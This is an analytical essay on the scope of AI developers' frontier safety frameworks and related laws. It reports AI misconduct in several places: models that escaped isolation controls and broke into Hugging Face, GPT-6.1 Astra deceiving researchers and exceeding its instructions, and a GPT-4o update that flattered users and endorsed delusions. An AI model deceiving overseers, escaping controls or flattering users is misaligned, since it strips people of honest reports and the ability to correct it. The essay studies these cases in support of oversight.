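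OpenAI repeated the same reasoning in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. The framework has a single risk category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but its two upper tiers describe only chemical and biological abilities. More than a year after the move, OpenAI was still promising to develop threat models for radiological and nuclear weapons.

Testing is difficult partly because companies lack access to knowledge that governments have. Meta notes that assessing certain catastrophic risks will necessarily involve government officials. OpenAI wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models, to have classified computers for testing them. Officials could then test a model's nuclear knowledge and tell the developer how it did without revealing the questions. A developer that cannot measure a danger itself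 can therefore look for someone who can, and OpenAI's promise to consult national security officials is a step toward doing so.

### What gets left out

Whether a developer can measure a danger depends on the tests it has, not on how bad the harm would be. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific dangers it can name and measure. He also criticises OpenAI for no longer explicitly mentioning "unknown unknowns", meaning dangers that nobody has yet identified. OpenAI can add such a danger once someone identifies it, but Mowshowitz thinks the old category was meant to help the company prepare before that happened.

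Developers probably cannot write a threshold for a danger they cannot describe, but they can still look for unexpected ones. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some do this by studying how people use released models and consulting experts in fields outside their frameworks' current scope. OpenAI also has Research Categories for dangers it can describe but not yet measure well.

Events in 2026 showed that a danger on the research list can become urgent before the tests for it are ready. According to OpenAI, the models that broke into Hugging Face first got around the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI already had a Research Category, Undermining Safeguards, for models that act against the restrictions placed on them. Its framework required safeguards to withstand such behaviour in any model rated High or Critical in a tracked area, but set no threshold for the behaviour itself. In August,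 OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

OpenAI does not seem to always apply the condition strictly. AI self-improvement is a Tracked Category, so OpenAI should have tests that closely follow the danger. Yet in June 2026 OpenAI wrote that policymakers "currently lack reliable ways to measure progress toward it" and urged the government to develop methods and benchmarks quickly. OpenAI may have better measurements than policymakers do, but its framework describes the risk as a "hard-to-track" acceleration in AI capabilities. Anthropic no longer tries to specify the tests for its thresholds in advance. Both companies evidently think some dangers are important enough to include while the tests are still imperfect.

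Measurability also does little to explain why developers leave out everyday harms, which are often easier to measure than catastrophes because they happen frequently enough to count. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, from July 2026, has a chapter on bias evaluations, separate from its chapter on the Preparedness Framework. Since OpenAI already tests for bias, if it keeps discrimination out of the framework, the reason must be one of its other criteria, most likely the high bar for severity.

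## A short list that governments can adopt and companies can keep to

Governments and rival companies may also find it easier to copy a framework that covers only a few concrete dangers, and a company's own staff may find it easier to follow one that leaves out the company's many other duties. California, New York and the European Union now have rules that call for published frameworks, so readers can compare the claim about governments with what lawmakers did.

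### A policy for others to copy

Anthropic wanted others to copy the RSP. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) says that the company's approach to risk should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". An exportable policy is practical and flexible enough for other developers to adopt, and Anthropic hoped that regulators might learn from it too. Anthropic's policy page still used the same three words in May 2026.

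In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic explains how it expected this to work. It built the policy from if-then commitments, which require the company to have particular safeguards in place if a model can do some dangerous thing. Once a model could, say, support the making of a biological weapon from start to finish, Anthropic would adopt the safeguards and share its evidence with other companies and governments, hoping that they would act as well. Someone who expects dangerous models next year and someone who expects them in 2050 can both accept such a commitment, because it takes effect only when the models arrive.

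At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leading developers made a joint promise of this type, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They pledged to publish frameworks for severe risks and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable without further safeguards. Anthropic counts the RSP as part of meeting its pledge. METR later listed twelve developers with published frameworks, including Naver in South Korea, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and the chip maker NVIDIA. The idea had spread quickly, but the Seoul pledge gave companies a reason to publish whatever they thought of the RSP, so the list isn't evidence that a narrow scope helped the idea spread.

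Anthropic doesn't say that a policy must cover few dangers to be exportable. The Frontier Model Forum comes closer when it says that countries agree more about extreme risks than about other harms. A fuller argument for a short list might be that legislators need no special training to see why a chatbot shouldn't help people make nerve gas, while legislators from different parties may never agree on whether its answers about immigration are biased. Governments also employ weapons scientists and security experts who can check a developer's results.

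A short list also limits what officials can do with their power. Anthropic's (2026) proposal for governments would require developers to test for four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under one of its options for enforcement, an agency could forbid a developer to release further models until it had corrected its violations. One of the proposal's suggested safeguards against overreach is that the agency should not favour or penalise a developer on grounds unrelated to these risks. If officials could block a model because it was bad for society, they could block it for its politics, which would be harder to do if they had to cite a risk such as biological weapons.

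This is a good argument, but Anthropic says it chose the four risks because the harm would be severe, difficult to reverse and plausibly within reach of frontier AI in the near term. Developers give much the same reasons for their own frameworks. Ease of legislation looks more like an advantage of the short list than the reason for it.

The list that Anthropic recommends to governments also differs from its own by adding offensive cyber operations and leaving out chemical weapons. In December 2025, Anthropic had summarised its earlier proposal for a federal law with different examples, which included nuclear and radiological harms but not cyberattacks. Such changes are reasonable while the technology moves this fast, and Anthropic expects more of them, but a government that copies the list gets one company's view at one moment.

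Anthropic has also found that a danger that is easy to explain can be hard to demonstrate. In its review of the RSP's first two and a half years, the company admits that the thresholds did little to create agreement about risk, because they were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models came out before it ended. The company adopted the stronger safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

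### What counts as catastrophic in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks from their largest models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of these things:

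- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The statute's definition requires both a certain size of harm and certain kinds of conduct, but it is easy to misread as broader. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists these criteria as if meeting any one were enough.

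If an AI agent running by itself tricks a bank into transferring $1.2 billion, that could meet the statute's definition, which includes theft by false pretence. The same theft falls outside the definition if a criminal gang directs the model at every step, because people are supervising it. A cyberattack in which a skilled hacker uses a model as an assistant is also excluded, although OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats that kind of help as a danger. If a chatbot's bad advice contributes to 60 suicides over a year, the definition doesn't cover them, because they are not a single incident and the chatbot did none of the things the statute lists.

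SB 53 also excludes information that people can find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). This resembles OpenAI's "net new" condition and solves the problem of creeping baselines in a similar way, because a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, attributes this approach to an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened. The group advised lawmakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of older technologies. The analysis describes deepfakes, bias, privacy violations and lost jobs as risks that have already had real effects, and calls widespread harm from malicious users or uncontrolled AI "less-established".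 Lawmakers therefore wrote the bill for the dangers with less evidence behind them, which counts against the idea that catastrophic risks are easier to verify.

New York took its definition from California. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used a different term and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, would have counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The law firm Davis Polk reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to California's law. They passed the changes in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the act's effective date. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended act has the same thresholds as California's law, 50 people and $1 billion,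 and covers the same kinds of conduct.

New York also copied California's wording. California's legislature said it intended "to create more transparency, but collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same sentence with "and" in place of "but". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the two laws require identical frameworks. A developer can therefore prepare one framework for both states, but New York's choice is not separate evidence that a narrow definition is best.

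### Where the European rules go further

The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how they can meet those duties. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, if they come from the capabilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. One unfair hiring decision would not qualify, but a developer can't dismiss discrimination merely because nobody would die, since EU law treats it as a matter of fundamental rights.

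METR (2025) has published a sample framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the Code's safety chapter. It includes harm to fundamental rights and to society at large among systemic risks, and has four main categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, developers must always assess these four, and also consider whether their models create other systemic risks.

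The table shows how the legal lists compare with the areas in which Anthropic and OpenAI have thresholds of their own.

| Danger | SB 53 and RAISE | EU Code | Anthropic: RSP 3.4 | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | Under study |
| Cyberattacks | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | No | Yes |
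| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes, as misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Mostly under study |
| Automated AI research | No | Not listed separately | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes | No | No |
| Other systemic risks | No | Developers must consider them | No | No |

All the lists include chemical and biological weapons but share little else. American lawmakers included nuclear weapons, which OpenAI had moved to its research list, and left out automated AI research, which both companies track. These differences suggest that lawmakers did not simply copy the companies' lists.

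So far, the EU's wider definition has added little to what the companies list. OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, uses "systemic risk" to cover both the Californian and the European concepts but lists only the four main categories. Anthropic's equivalent has nearly the same list. Both companies may have considered discrimination or threats to privacy and concluded that their models posed no systemic risk of that kind, but neither lists a category for them. Harmful manipulation is the only risk on these lists that neither company includes in its own framework.

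### Where the laws came from

Governments seem to have taken the idea of a published framework from the companies. California's legislature finds in SB 53 that the major developers had already made such frameworks an "industry best practice", though not all of them reported enough for the public to rely on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. Anthropic also writes that the frameworks required under the EU Code build on its RSP.

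The definition of catastrophic risk has other origins. The Assembly committee traces SB 53 to an earlier Californian bill, the EU AI Act and the expert group's report. The threshold of 50 deaths or injuries doesn't resemble anything in Anthropic's or OpenAI's frameworks. It was 100 in a previous draft, according to the committee's analysis, so lawmakers lowered it even as they weakened other parts of the bill.

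The earlier bill, SB 1047, also dealt with catastrophic harm. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire outside auditors, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have overseen the rules. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, objecting among other things that it ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, took part in critical decisions or used sensitive data. His objection was to which systems the bill covered, not to the length of its list of harms. A year later he signed SB 53, which dealt with similar dangers but mostly required companies to disclose what they were doing. Both bills were narrow in scope, so SB 53's lighter duties probably did more than its scope to get it passed.

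Everyday harms aren't especially hard to legislate, either. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, most state AI laws and bills deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and RAISE is an exception. Those laws usually regulate businesses that use AI, not the companies that build the largest models. That difference may be a reason to keep the two kinds of law separate, but it doesn't show that legislators find everyday harms harder to understand than catastrophic ones.

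Anthropic endorsed SB 53, saying that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and many other frontier developers already did. In a letter to the legislature, it praised the bill for requiring disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and warned that without such a law competition might tempt companies to cut back their safety work. Anthropic is the only leading frontier developer on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers made further changes. OpenAI, Google and Meta aren't on the lists, but they may still have had a position, because trade groups often speak for companies that prefer not to comment publicly.

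According to the committee, lawmakers narrowed the bill to answer its opponents. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue at which the main duties apply from $100 million to $500 million. They also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, for example by adding the exclusion for publicly available information. Three of the trade groups, however, objected in a joint letter that the law would miss dangerous models from small companies, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. In the arguments the committee quotes, nobody asks lawmakers to remove bias, fraud or propaganda, since the bill already dealt only with catastrophic risks.

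Anthropic's proposal of June 2026, though only one company's, doesn't fit the suspicion that developers want a narrow law because it would displace broader ones. It would let a federal law override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the proposal's toughest measures, and only for specific functions such as testing for catastrophic risk. States could still regulate everything else, and people could still sue under state law.

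Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the EU Code. It singled out the assessment of catastrophic risks, particularly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and did not comment on the Code's wider list. It also urged the EU to keep the rules flexible, arguing that the industry was still working out how to assess systemic risks and that different risks need different methods.

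Narrow commitments may be easier to check, but SB 53 makes little use of this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law holds companies to their own commitments but includes no systematic way to verify that they comply. The state has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of its attorney general. Anthropic later proposed a federal requirement that each developer bring in an independent evaluator with access to its unredacted risk report and its most capable models. An evaluator could probably examine four risks in more depth than forty, so a short list may prove more useful for inspection than it was in passing the law.

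SB 53 also makes the list harder to change. Every year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic revised the RSP's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in a routine update in May 2026, but lawmakers would have to amend the statute to add a danger to SB 53's list.

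### Keeping the policy short

Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the policy may meet some legal requirements but is "not designed to be comprehensive". Where the law requires something more or different, Anthropic uses separate documents so that the policy can stay short.

The worry is scope creep, in which a document grows as people add one worthwhile item after another. Anthropic meant the RSP to be a "forcing function" that would make staff treat certain safeguards as conditions for launching a model. It reports some success, since the need to comply pushed it to develop better filters for dangerous chemical and biological content. But this only works if people believe that failing a condition will stop the launch. If the policy also covered copyright, accessibility and age checks, most failures would be minor and managers would get used to granting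 exceptions. An exception for a failed test of biological weapons risk might then start to look routine.

Anthropic offers no evidence that this would happen, and a company could guard against it by marking a few rules as absolute. The danger is still plausible, especially in a company that releases a new model every few months.

Legal duties give companies another reason to keep the documents separate. Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each failure to follow its own published framework, so a careful lawyer would include only what the company is sure it can do. A voluntary policy can contain more ambitious goals, and the company can revise it without checking each new version against the laws of two American states and the EU.

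### Two documents at each company

OpenAI and Anthropic now each have a voluntary policy and a compliance document. OpenAI's two documents set very different thresholds. Its voluntary Preparedness Framework refers to "thousands" of deaths or grave injuries, or "hundreds of billions" of dollars. Its compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, the compliance document's threshold is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for money. OpenAI acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. The compliance document's figure of 50 also excludes serious injuries, which SB 53 counts towards its own 50, though OpenAI gives the figure only as an example of what the document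 covers.

The lower bar has had little effect on OpenAI's capability thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, the upper two tiers in the compliance document describe the same abilities as High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework, including the comparison with tools available in 2021. The top tier for cyberattacks also matches Critical. This makes some sense, because a model that could help a novice make a nerve agent might contribute to 60 deaths or 6,000. It also means the number of deaths in a definition matters less than the kinds of danger a company decides to look for.

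Anthropic published its counterpart, the Frontier Compliance Framework, in December 2025. It covered cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic had added harmful manipulation, probably because of the EU Code. Anthropic describes the RSP as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law, but the compliance framework covers more kinds of danger than the RSP does, including cyberattacks.

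The compliance documents weaken the argument from scope creep. Once the law required it, both companies assessed more dangers without lengthening their main policies. A wish to keep the RSP short can explain why Anthropic has a second document, but not why cyberattacks belong in the second document and automated research in the RSP. To explain that, Anthropic has to rely on severity and its other reasons for ranking one danger above another. Coverage in the compliance documents can also be thin. OpenAI, for example, calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and has set no tiers for it.

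Having two documents also affects which promises a government can enforce. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its frontier AI framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both designated their compliance documents as that framework. When Anthropic published its own, it praised the law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments as competition grew. Two months later, in version 3.0 of the RSP, it dropped its promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. The duty to comply would have covered that promise only if the compliance document also contained it. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That rule should cover the RSP too, but a company does not make a false statement by openly changing its policy.

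## Leaving other harms to usage policies and product safety teams

Developers also defend the limit by saying that a framework is only one part of their safety work. In the current RSP, Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks are "not the only risks we consider important", and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. In the footnote that defines severe harm, OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below that bar. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) divides the company's work between frontier risks and "non-frontier risks", and says the company tracks and reduces both.

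Microsoft's framework, from February 2025, covers threats to national security and large-scale threats to public safety. It complements a wider governance programme for the company's AI products, just as Google DeepMind's framework complements other work.

Leaving fraud or bias out of a framework does little harm to victims if other teams handle those problems well. That depends on whether those teams run the right tests and whether the developer listens when they want to delay a launch.

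### What the other layers do

Anthropic's usage policy bans fraud, for example, and sets conditions on some legitimate uses. A business that uses Claude to give consumers legal or medical advice must have a qualified professional check the output, and must tell consumers that AI was involved. The danger of such advice depends a good deal on who receives it and whether anyone checks it, and a usage policy can regulate both.

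Developers also write rules for the models themselves. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave, including when they should refuse a request and whose instructions take priority when a business and its customer disagree. OpenAI keeps revising it, and the company's *Safety* page lists an update from 29 October 2026. Anthropic's counterpart is a public constitution describing the character and values it wants Claude to have.

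Developers test for some ordinary harms before a release. OpenAI recruits outside specialists to look for problems that include societal harms, and reports on fairness and bias in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic said in August 2025 that, while evaluating a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that spammers could use the tool to write and send more spam. In response, it built new ways to detect this and added an option to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

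After a release, the work passes to what OpenAI calls its platform safety teams. They write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models and how the models behave, act against violators, and report what they learn to the teams that build the next model. Much of the monitoring is automated. OpenAI has used GPT-4 to help draft content policies and make moderation decisions. This let the company refine its policies faster and spared human moderators from viewing some of the abusive material.

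Some tools work outside the product. OpenAI attached metadata to every image from its DALL·E 3 model so that people could check where the image came from. This helps when users leave the metadata in place, but someone who wants to pass off a fake photograph as real can remove it.

Anthropic explained in April 2025 how it decides how to address this wider range of harms. It considers physical, psychological, economic, and societal effects, as well as effects on people's autonomy. For each, it looks at factors such as how likely the harm is, how many people it would affect, how long it would last, how much the technology contributes, and whether it can practically be reduced.

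Several of these factors resemble OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category, but Anthropic doesn't require a harm to meet them all, so a mild but very common harm can still justify a good deal of work. This approach helps a team decide how much to do about hundreds of problems. It is less useful to outsiders judging whether Anthropic did enough about one of them, because the company doesn't commit to any action based on how a harm scores on any factor.

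### The same tools, with different standards of proof

Frontier safety frameworks also depend on usage policies and product safety teams. For models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic's recommended safeguards include a system for quickly detecting and acting on violations of its Usage Policy. OpenAI's framework lists monitoring, account bans and identity checks among its possible safeguards. The same monitoring team could catch both someone trying to make a chemical weapon and someone running a romance scam.

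The two cases differ in how much a developer has to prove. Once a model reaches a High threshold, OpenAI requires a Safeguards Report that lists the ways severe harm could occur, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the remaining risk. The framework suggests measurements such as how quickly the company fixes a known way around its refusals and how many accounts a hired tester can open without anyone noticing.

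OpenAI could ask the same questions about fraud, measuring what share of known scammers it catches and how many messages a typical scammer sends before losing the account. It may well do this internally, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a rule that makes a release depend on the results, as the frameworks do for weapons.

### Who can stop a release

The table compares the authority behind the frameworks with that behind the other layers. "Not public" means the company does not appear to have published a rule, though it may have one.

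| | Anthropic: RSP 3.4 | Anthropic: other layers | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 | OpenAI: other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model | Any use of the models; tests before major releases | Any release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address | Any use of the products; tests before releases |
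| Written threshold | Four capability thresholds | Lists of banned and restricted uses. Test results that would block a release: not public | High and Critical levels in three areas | Usage policies and the Model Spec. Test results that would block a release: mostly not public |
| Who decides | The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Safeguards staff enforce the policy. Release decisions: not public | The CEO or someone the CEO designates, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Platform safety teams enforce the policies. Release decisions: mostly not public |
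| Power to stop a release | Yes, but the policy requires a delay only in limited circumstances | Not public | Yes. A High model needs adequate safeguards first, and the board can reverse a decision | Yes, for problems with model behaviour, since May 2025. A board committee can also delay major releases |
| Publication | Risk Reports, with redactions | System cards and reports on misuse | Test results and the reasoning behind major releases | System cards and reports on misuse |
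| Outside review | Required if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report is heavily redacted, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks. Also a roughly yearly check on procedure | General requirement: not public | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and suitable testers are available | A network of outside testers. General requirement: not public |

The frameworks give limited power to people independent of company leadership. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can make decisions without it. At Anthropic, the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company. Anthropic needs approval from the board and the trust only if its case for going ahead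 depends heavily on other companies' models already creating risk.

Ordinarily, the executives who decide whether a model is too dangerous in biology could also block its release for being too flattering. The frameworks help by settling some arguments in advance. An OpenAI employee who finds that a model has reached the High threshold in biology can point to a rule that forbids its release without adequate safeguards, but one who thinks a model encourages lonely people to depend on it first has to persuade colleagues that this is bad enough to delay a launch.

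At OpenAI, such objections can go to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which the company says can delay a major release "until safety concerns are resolved". That wording doesn't limit the concerns to catastrophic ones, but the committee can act only on problems that somebody brings to it.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025, ten days after publishing version 2 of its framework, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, so that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) cites widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI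 began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

The Preparedness Framework did not apply to this release. It covers minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability, and flattery does not improve a model's abilities in biology or hacking. OpenAI had also just written in the framework that it would continue to study its models' effects on emotional well-being as part of its other work. It therefore had to rely on the Model Spec and its product tests to catch the problem.

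Sycophancy was already against the Model Spec, but OpenAI had no test for it that could block a launch. OpenAI said the safety tests that could block one dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, adds that OpenAI had asked its testers to concentrate on tone and style. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but users liked the new version in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, and OpenAI launched it.

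The article attributes the fault to training that relied too heavily on what users liked in the short term. If so, the A/B tests were badly suited to finding it, because they measured roughly what the training had rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both. The testers' unease was the only independent evidence OpenAI had, and the company had no rule for how to weigh it against good A/B results.

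Users noticed the problem within days, and OpenAI corrected it quickly. Developers say ordinary faults should be found this way. But finding it after release still exposed many people to it, since *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI linked the behaviour to mental health risks and emotional over-reliance, and withdrawing the update could not help anyone who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

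OpenAI said it would change its training methods and the model's standing instructions, and let more users try new versions before release. The most important change was to its launch process. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy*, OpenAI promised to treat problems with model behaviour as a reason to block a launch, as it already did with other safety risks. It also promised to act on testers' impressions even if the A/B results looked good.

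This supports the developers' claim in one respect, because OpenAI gave the other layer more authority without adding sycophancy to the framework. But it made the promise in a blog post and published no threshold. If OpenAI overruled its testers again, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had broken the promise or had judged the problem to be minor.

### The sexualised images made with Grok

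xAI's chatbot Grok is part of the social network X, where users could ask it to edit a photograph simply by replying to the post that contained it. From late December 2025, large numbers of people asked Grok to undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis, and it posted the results publicly. Some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, roughly 190 a minute. It estimated that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

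xAI's framework deals with misuse on the scale of weapons and major cyberattacks, and with loss of control, so it did not apply. The company's acceptable use policy did. It banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children.

A basic product test should have caught the problem before xAI made the feature so easy to use. A tester would only have had to upload a picture of a clothed adult and ask Grok to remove the clothes. Some catastrophic risks are hard to test for because the tests require a laboratory or classified information, but this one would not have. xAI also had reason to run such a test, because in August 2025 it had launched an image and video tool with a "spicy" setting for adult material.

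Instead, the people in the pictures, other users and journalists drew attention to the problem. X at first warned that it would punish users who made illegal content. On 9 January it allowed only paying subscribers to generate images through Grok's replies, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom had opened an investigation.

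xAI has not published enough for outsiders to know whether its staff missed the problem or saw it and lacked the authority to hold the feature back. Either way, the usage policy did little good on its own. It told users what they must not do, while the product did it for them on request.

The delay also shows that a harm can be easy to correct and still continue for weeks. OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update three days after releasing it, but X took more than two weeks to impose its main restriction, and did so under pressure from several governments. X could not recall the copies that people had already saved.

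It doesn't follow that xAI should have put sexualised images in its framework. A company that fails to enforce its usage policy might neglect a framework too. In this case, regulators and the threat of being blocked probably did more than any internal document would have. But the case shows that the existence of another layer, such as a usage policy, doesn't prove that a harm is under control.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

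On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained that the model had shown what OpenAI considered high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for instructions.

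Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. That would have made the faults more serious, because a person who leaves a model to do a long task alone depends on an honest account of what it did.

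Alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave, caught this. The framework's thresholds mostly concern what a model is able to do, and they had not prevented the release of the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that model's general release on 3 September, despite its Critical rating in cybersecurity. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI held back the successor because of its behaviour.

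It is harder to tell whether the framework played a part. Once a model is rated High or Critical in certain areas, including cybersecurity, the framework also requires safeguards against misalignment. One argument OpenAI can then offer is that the model has shown "sufficiently minimal indications of misaligned behaviors like deception or scheming". OpenAI would have struggled to make that argument for GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could have relied on a different one, such as close monitoring of everything the model does. The framework therefore did not necessarily rule out a release.

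Jain's statement refers to a bar that the model failed to meet, but OpenAI does not appear to have explained where the bar is written down or whether the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, lists alignment testing among the company's safeguards for models in internal use, before the protections it adds for customers. OpenAI is preparing a new version of the framework, which may clarify how these tests fit in.

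The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned flagship release because of how a model behaves, even without announcing that the model has crossed a new capability threshold. It is weaker evidence about everyday harms, because a deceptive agent with advanced hacking skills is close to the disasters the framework is meant to prevent, and OpenAI had dealt with a break-in by its own models that summer. Nobody yet knows whether the company would hold back a flagship model that was safe in those respects but encouraged unhealthy attachment in some users.

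### Harms that a release gate cannot see

The developers' best reply is that different harms need different tools, and that a check before release works poorly for harms that depend on context. Suppose someone asks a model for a polite letter telling tenants to pay their rent into a new bank account. Landlords and fraudsters both send such letters, and the text can be identical. A test of the model's abilities therefore can't separate the two uses, and a model made unable to write the letter for fraudsters would also be unable to write it for landlords.

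If one in 10,000 people who ask for this letter were a fraudster, a filter that stopped every fraudster but also wrongly stopped 1% of honest users would block one fraudster and about 100 honest landlords in every 10,000 requests. Most of the landlords would go to another chatbot, and the fraudster presumably would too.

A team that monitors accounts has more evidence. If one customer requests 50 such letters in an afternoon, each in the name of a different landlord, the team can investigate and close that account without affecting anyone else. Some victims may lose money first, which is tolerable if banks can recover part of it and the alternative is to refuse thousands of honest customers. Acting only after some people have been harmed would not be acceptable with a contagious pathogen, and far fewer people have an innocent reason to ask how to make one more deadly.

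Monitoring teams can also adapt faster. Fraudsters change their methods from week to week, and a test written before release covers only the scams its designers thought of. A developer can revise a usage policy or detection system without retraining the model or delaying the next one.

This reply is convincing for fraud and for many harms that depend on how a customer uses ordinary text. It is less convincing for GPT-4o and Grok. GPT-4o flattered users who had done nothing wrong, so there were no abusive accounts to ban. Many Grok accounts could have been banned, but digitally undressing a stranger in a photograph and posting the result is unacceptable in almost any context. In both cases, a modest test before launch could have found the fault.

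OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o episode suggests that a developer can deal with such cases without expanding its frontier safety framework. It can run a separate release check for ordinary harms, with lighter safeguards and quicker decisions. Outsiders could rely on that check only if the developer published what result stops a launch and who has the authority to enforce it.

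## The case for a wider scope

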